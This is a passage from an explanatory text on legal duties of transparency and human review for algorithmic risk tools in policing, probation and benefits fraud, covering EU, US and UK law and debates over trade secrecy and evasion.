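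Police units compare airline passenger data with databases and with criteria fixed in advance to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), the Court of Justice held that the law on passenger data rules out self-learning systems that can change these criteria or their weights without human review. It added that the opacity of such AI could make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective legal remedy.

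The ruling also requires an officer to review each match individually. The Court stressed the need for this, noting that reviews in 2018 and 2019 found at least five in six of the people flagged to be false matches. Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court, but the authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage. In court, the judge and generally the passenger must be able to examine the criteria.

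This ruling is the most directly relevant to police. It interprets one law on passenger data, so it does not ban black-box tools throughout policing. But the right to an effective remedy applies whenever authorities act under EU law, and a defence lawyer could raise the same objection to a reoffending score that nobody can explain.

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated her creditworthiness. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

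A benefits office therefore cannot avoid those rules by having an inspector approve every score. The ruling concerned the GDPR, so it does not bind police directly, but the Directive's wording is similar enough that a lawyer could argue by analogy. The 95% acceptance rate reported for VioGén would be relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a case.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the EU decided what an explanation under the GDPR must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to learn which of her data the check had used and how, in a form she could understand. A counterfactual explanation, showing how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough, but a complex formula alone would not.

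If a benefits tool had scored Adam, the office might tell him that two arrests instead of three would have put him below the threshold. He could then challenge the duplicate. The ruling gives him a right to such an explanation only for automated decisions, but under *SCHUFA* a score can count as an automated decision if an inspector relies on it heavily. If the police had scored him, he would have to rely on national law, the weaker rights in the Directive or, once it applies, Article 86.

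### Warnings and open formulas in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act for police. The best-known ruling, *State v. Loomis* (2016), binds only courts in Wisconsin. Eric Loomis argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS risk scores because the tool's developer kept the formula secret. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required judges to give other reasons that support the sentence.

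The court required five written warnings in any presentence report that contains COMPAS scores:

- The company has kept secret how the tool weighs its factors.
- The scores rest on group data and can't identify a particular high-risk individual.
- Nobody had validated the tool on people in Wisconsin, an entry that courts must update if somebody does.
- Some studies have asked whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
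- Its developers made it for decisions by the prison and probation authorities, not for sentencing.

The judge and the defendant both learn that the tool has limits, but not how often it is wrong. A judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" can't tell whether to discount a high score slightly or ignore it. The court also reasoned that Loomis could check his own answers and criminal record. That check could have revealed a duplicate arrest, but not whether the duplicate had changed his score.

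Federal agencies must follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Certain law-enforcement uses are presumed to be high-impact. Agencies must test these tools before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who use them and offer affected people a human review or appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements.

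Under most of these duties, the information goes to the agency and its staff. The previous memorandum, from 2024, also required agencies to notify people when the use of AI in a decision had harmed them, but M-25-21 dropped that as a separate requirement. Neither memorandum covers state or local police, so M-25-21 could apply to a border agency's risk score but not to the Fargo detectives' face search. For PATTERN, the federal prison tool, Congress went further in 2018 and ordered the Justice Department to publish the system on its website.

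Some states also require openness. A 2019 Idaho law lets the public inspect the records behind any pretrial risk tool, including the data used to build and validate it. Defendants may see all the calculations and data behind their own scores, and nobody may block this in a criminal case by claiming trade secrecy. California requires its pretrial services to publish a tool's questions, scoring and weights, and to validate the tool at least every three years. Adam's lawyer could repeat the calculation under Idaho's rule, but California's serves the public better because people can see whether the tool still works.

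### Records and review in the United Kingdom

The duties in British data law also depend on how much a human contributes to a decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions, including the separate rules for police. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". If such a decision also has a significant adverse effect on someone, the police force must tell them about it, hear their objections, and let them obtain human review and contest the result.

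Police can withhold these safeguards to protect an investigation or public security, among other reasons, but they must then have a person reconsider the decision with meaningful involvement. This is a sensible substitute when a suspect can't be told, but it helps only if the reviewer has information beyond the score. A force that classes all its tools as decision support avoids these duties, so it should be able to show what its officers contributed to the decisions.

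Equality law covers tools of every kind. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not done enough to check whether its live facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer would not release details of its training data for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable, but held that the police still had their own duty to check for bias. British police must therefore obtain enough information to investigate bias, even if no statute requires the supplier to provide it.

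In 2023, chief constables agreed a covenant under which police forces should use AI in ways that are lawful, transparent and explainable. The covenant does not specify which error rates an officer should see, and a defendant can't enforce it as they could a statute.

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for public records of a tool's purpose, data, workings, risks and human oversight. Government policy requires central departments and some of their agencies to use it, so it should cover probation tools. Police forces do not have to use it, and departments may leave out sensitive details.

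### Should trade secrets limit disclosure?

Suppliers object that competitors could copy a published model. A company that spent years on a face-matching program might stop selling it to police if every defendant could obtain its code, and police would then lose a tool that a points table can't replace.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for error rates, because a competitor can't rebuild a program from the number of people it wrongly flagged in Multnomah County. It is also weak for short questionnaires, since the developers of OxRec and the PSA published theirs and services in several places still adopted them. The case is strongest for the inner workings of complex image software, but an officer couldn't use those details.

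In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically let companies withhold explanations to protect trade secrets. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. This protects the company from its competitors without letting it judge its own claim. But someone contesting closer supervision is unlikely to pay for an expert, so the service should have the software examined independently before using it.

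Idaho's approach is simpler and suits pretrial questionnaires, because services have open alternatives to them. If it applied to every kind of software, police might have fewer suppliers. A force can avoid much of the conflict by demanding access for its auditors when it buys the tool, because a supplier has more reason to agree while it is still trying to win the contract.

### Would disclosure help people evade the tool?

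Enforcement services also object that offenders will learn how to avoid a flag. This objection is stronger in fraud inspection and border control than in probation. A claimant, for example, can change a figure on a form. Adam can't become older or erase his real arrests, and if he attends his next hearing because he has read that missing one adds five points, the court gets what it wanted.

Suppose a benefits office flags claims whose stated rent exceeds 40% of income, and this catches 400 of 1,000 fraudulent claims. The office also inspects a random 5% of unflagged claims, which catches 30 of the other 600. If the office publishes the rule and half of the 400 fraudsters lower their stated rent to avoid the flag, the flag catches 200 and the random checks catch 40 of the remaining 800. The total falls from 430 to 240, because the random checks catch only 10 more claims while the flag catches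 200 fewer.

The Dutch government used this argument to defend SyRI, a system that combined official data to find possible benefit and tax fraud. The government withheld the risk model and indicators so that people could not adapt to them. In 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not verify how the system worked. The court did not require the government to publish every indicator, but with the model and indicators completely secret, people could not defend themselves and judges could not check for discrimination.

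There are less drastic ways to protect a tool. The benefits office could publish what data it uses, how many flagged claims turn out to be honest and how results differ between groups, while keeping the 40% threshold secret. It could reveal the threshold to a claimant who contests a decision, and to an auditor at any time. Some claimants would share the threshold, so the office would have to change its rules now and then, which it should do anyway as patterns of fraud change.

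Accuracy figures can also be sensitive. A smuggler could exploit the knowledge that a face-matching program fails in poor light or that a border tool performs badly on one route, so services have a fair reason to keep such details out of a public register. But officers need these details most, to know when to doubt a score, and neither trade secrecy nor the fear of evasion is a good reason to withhold them from officers.
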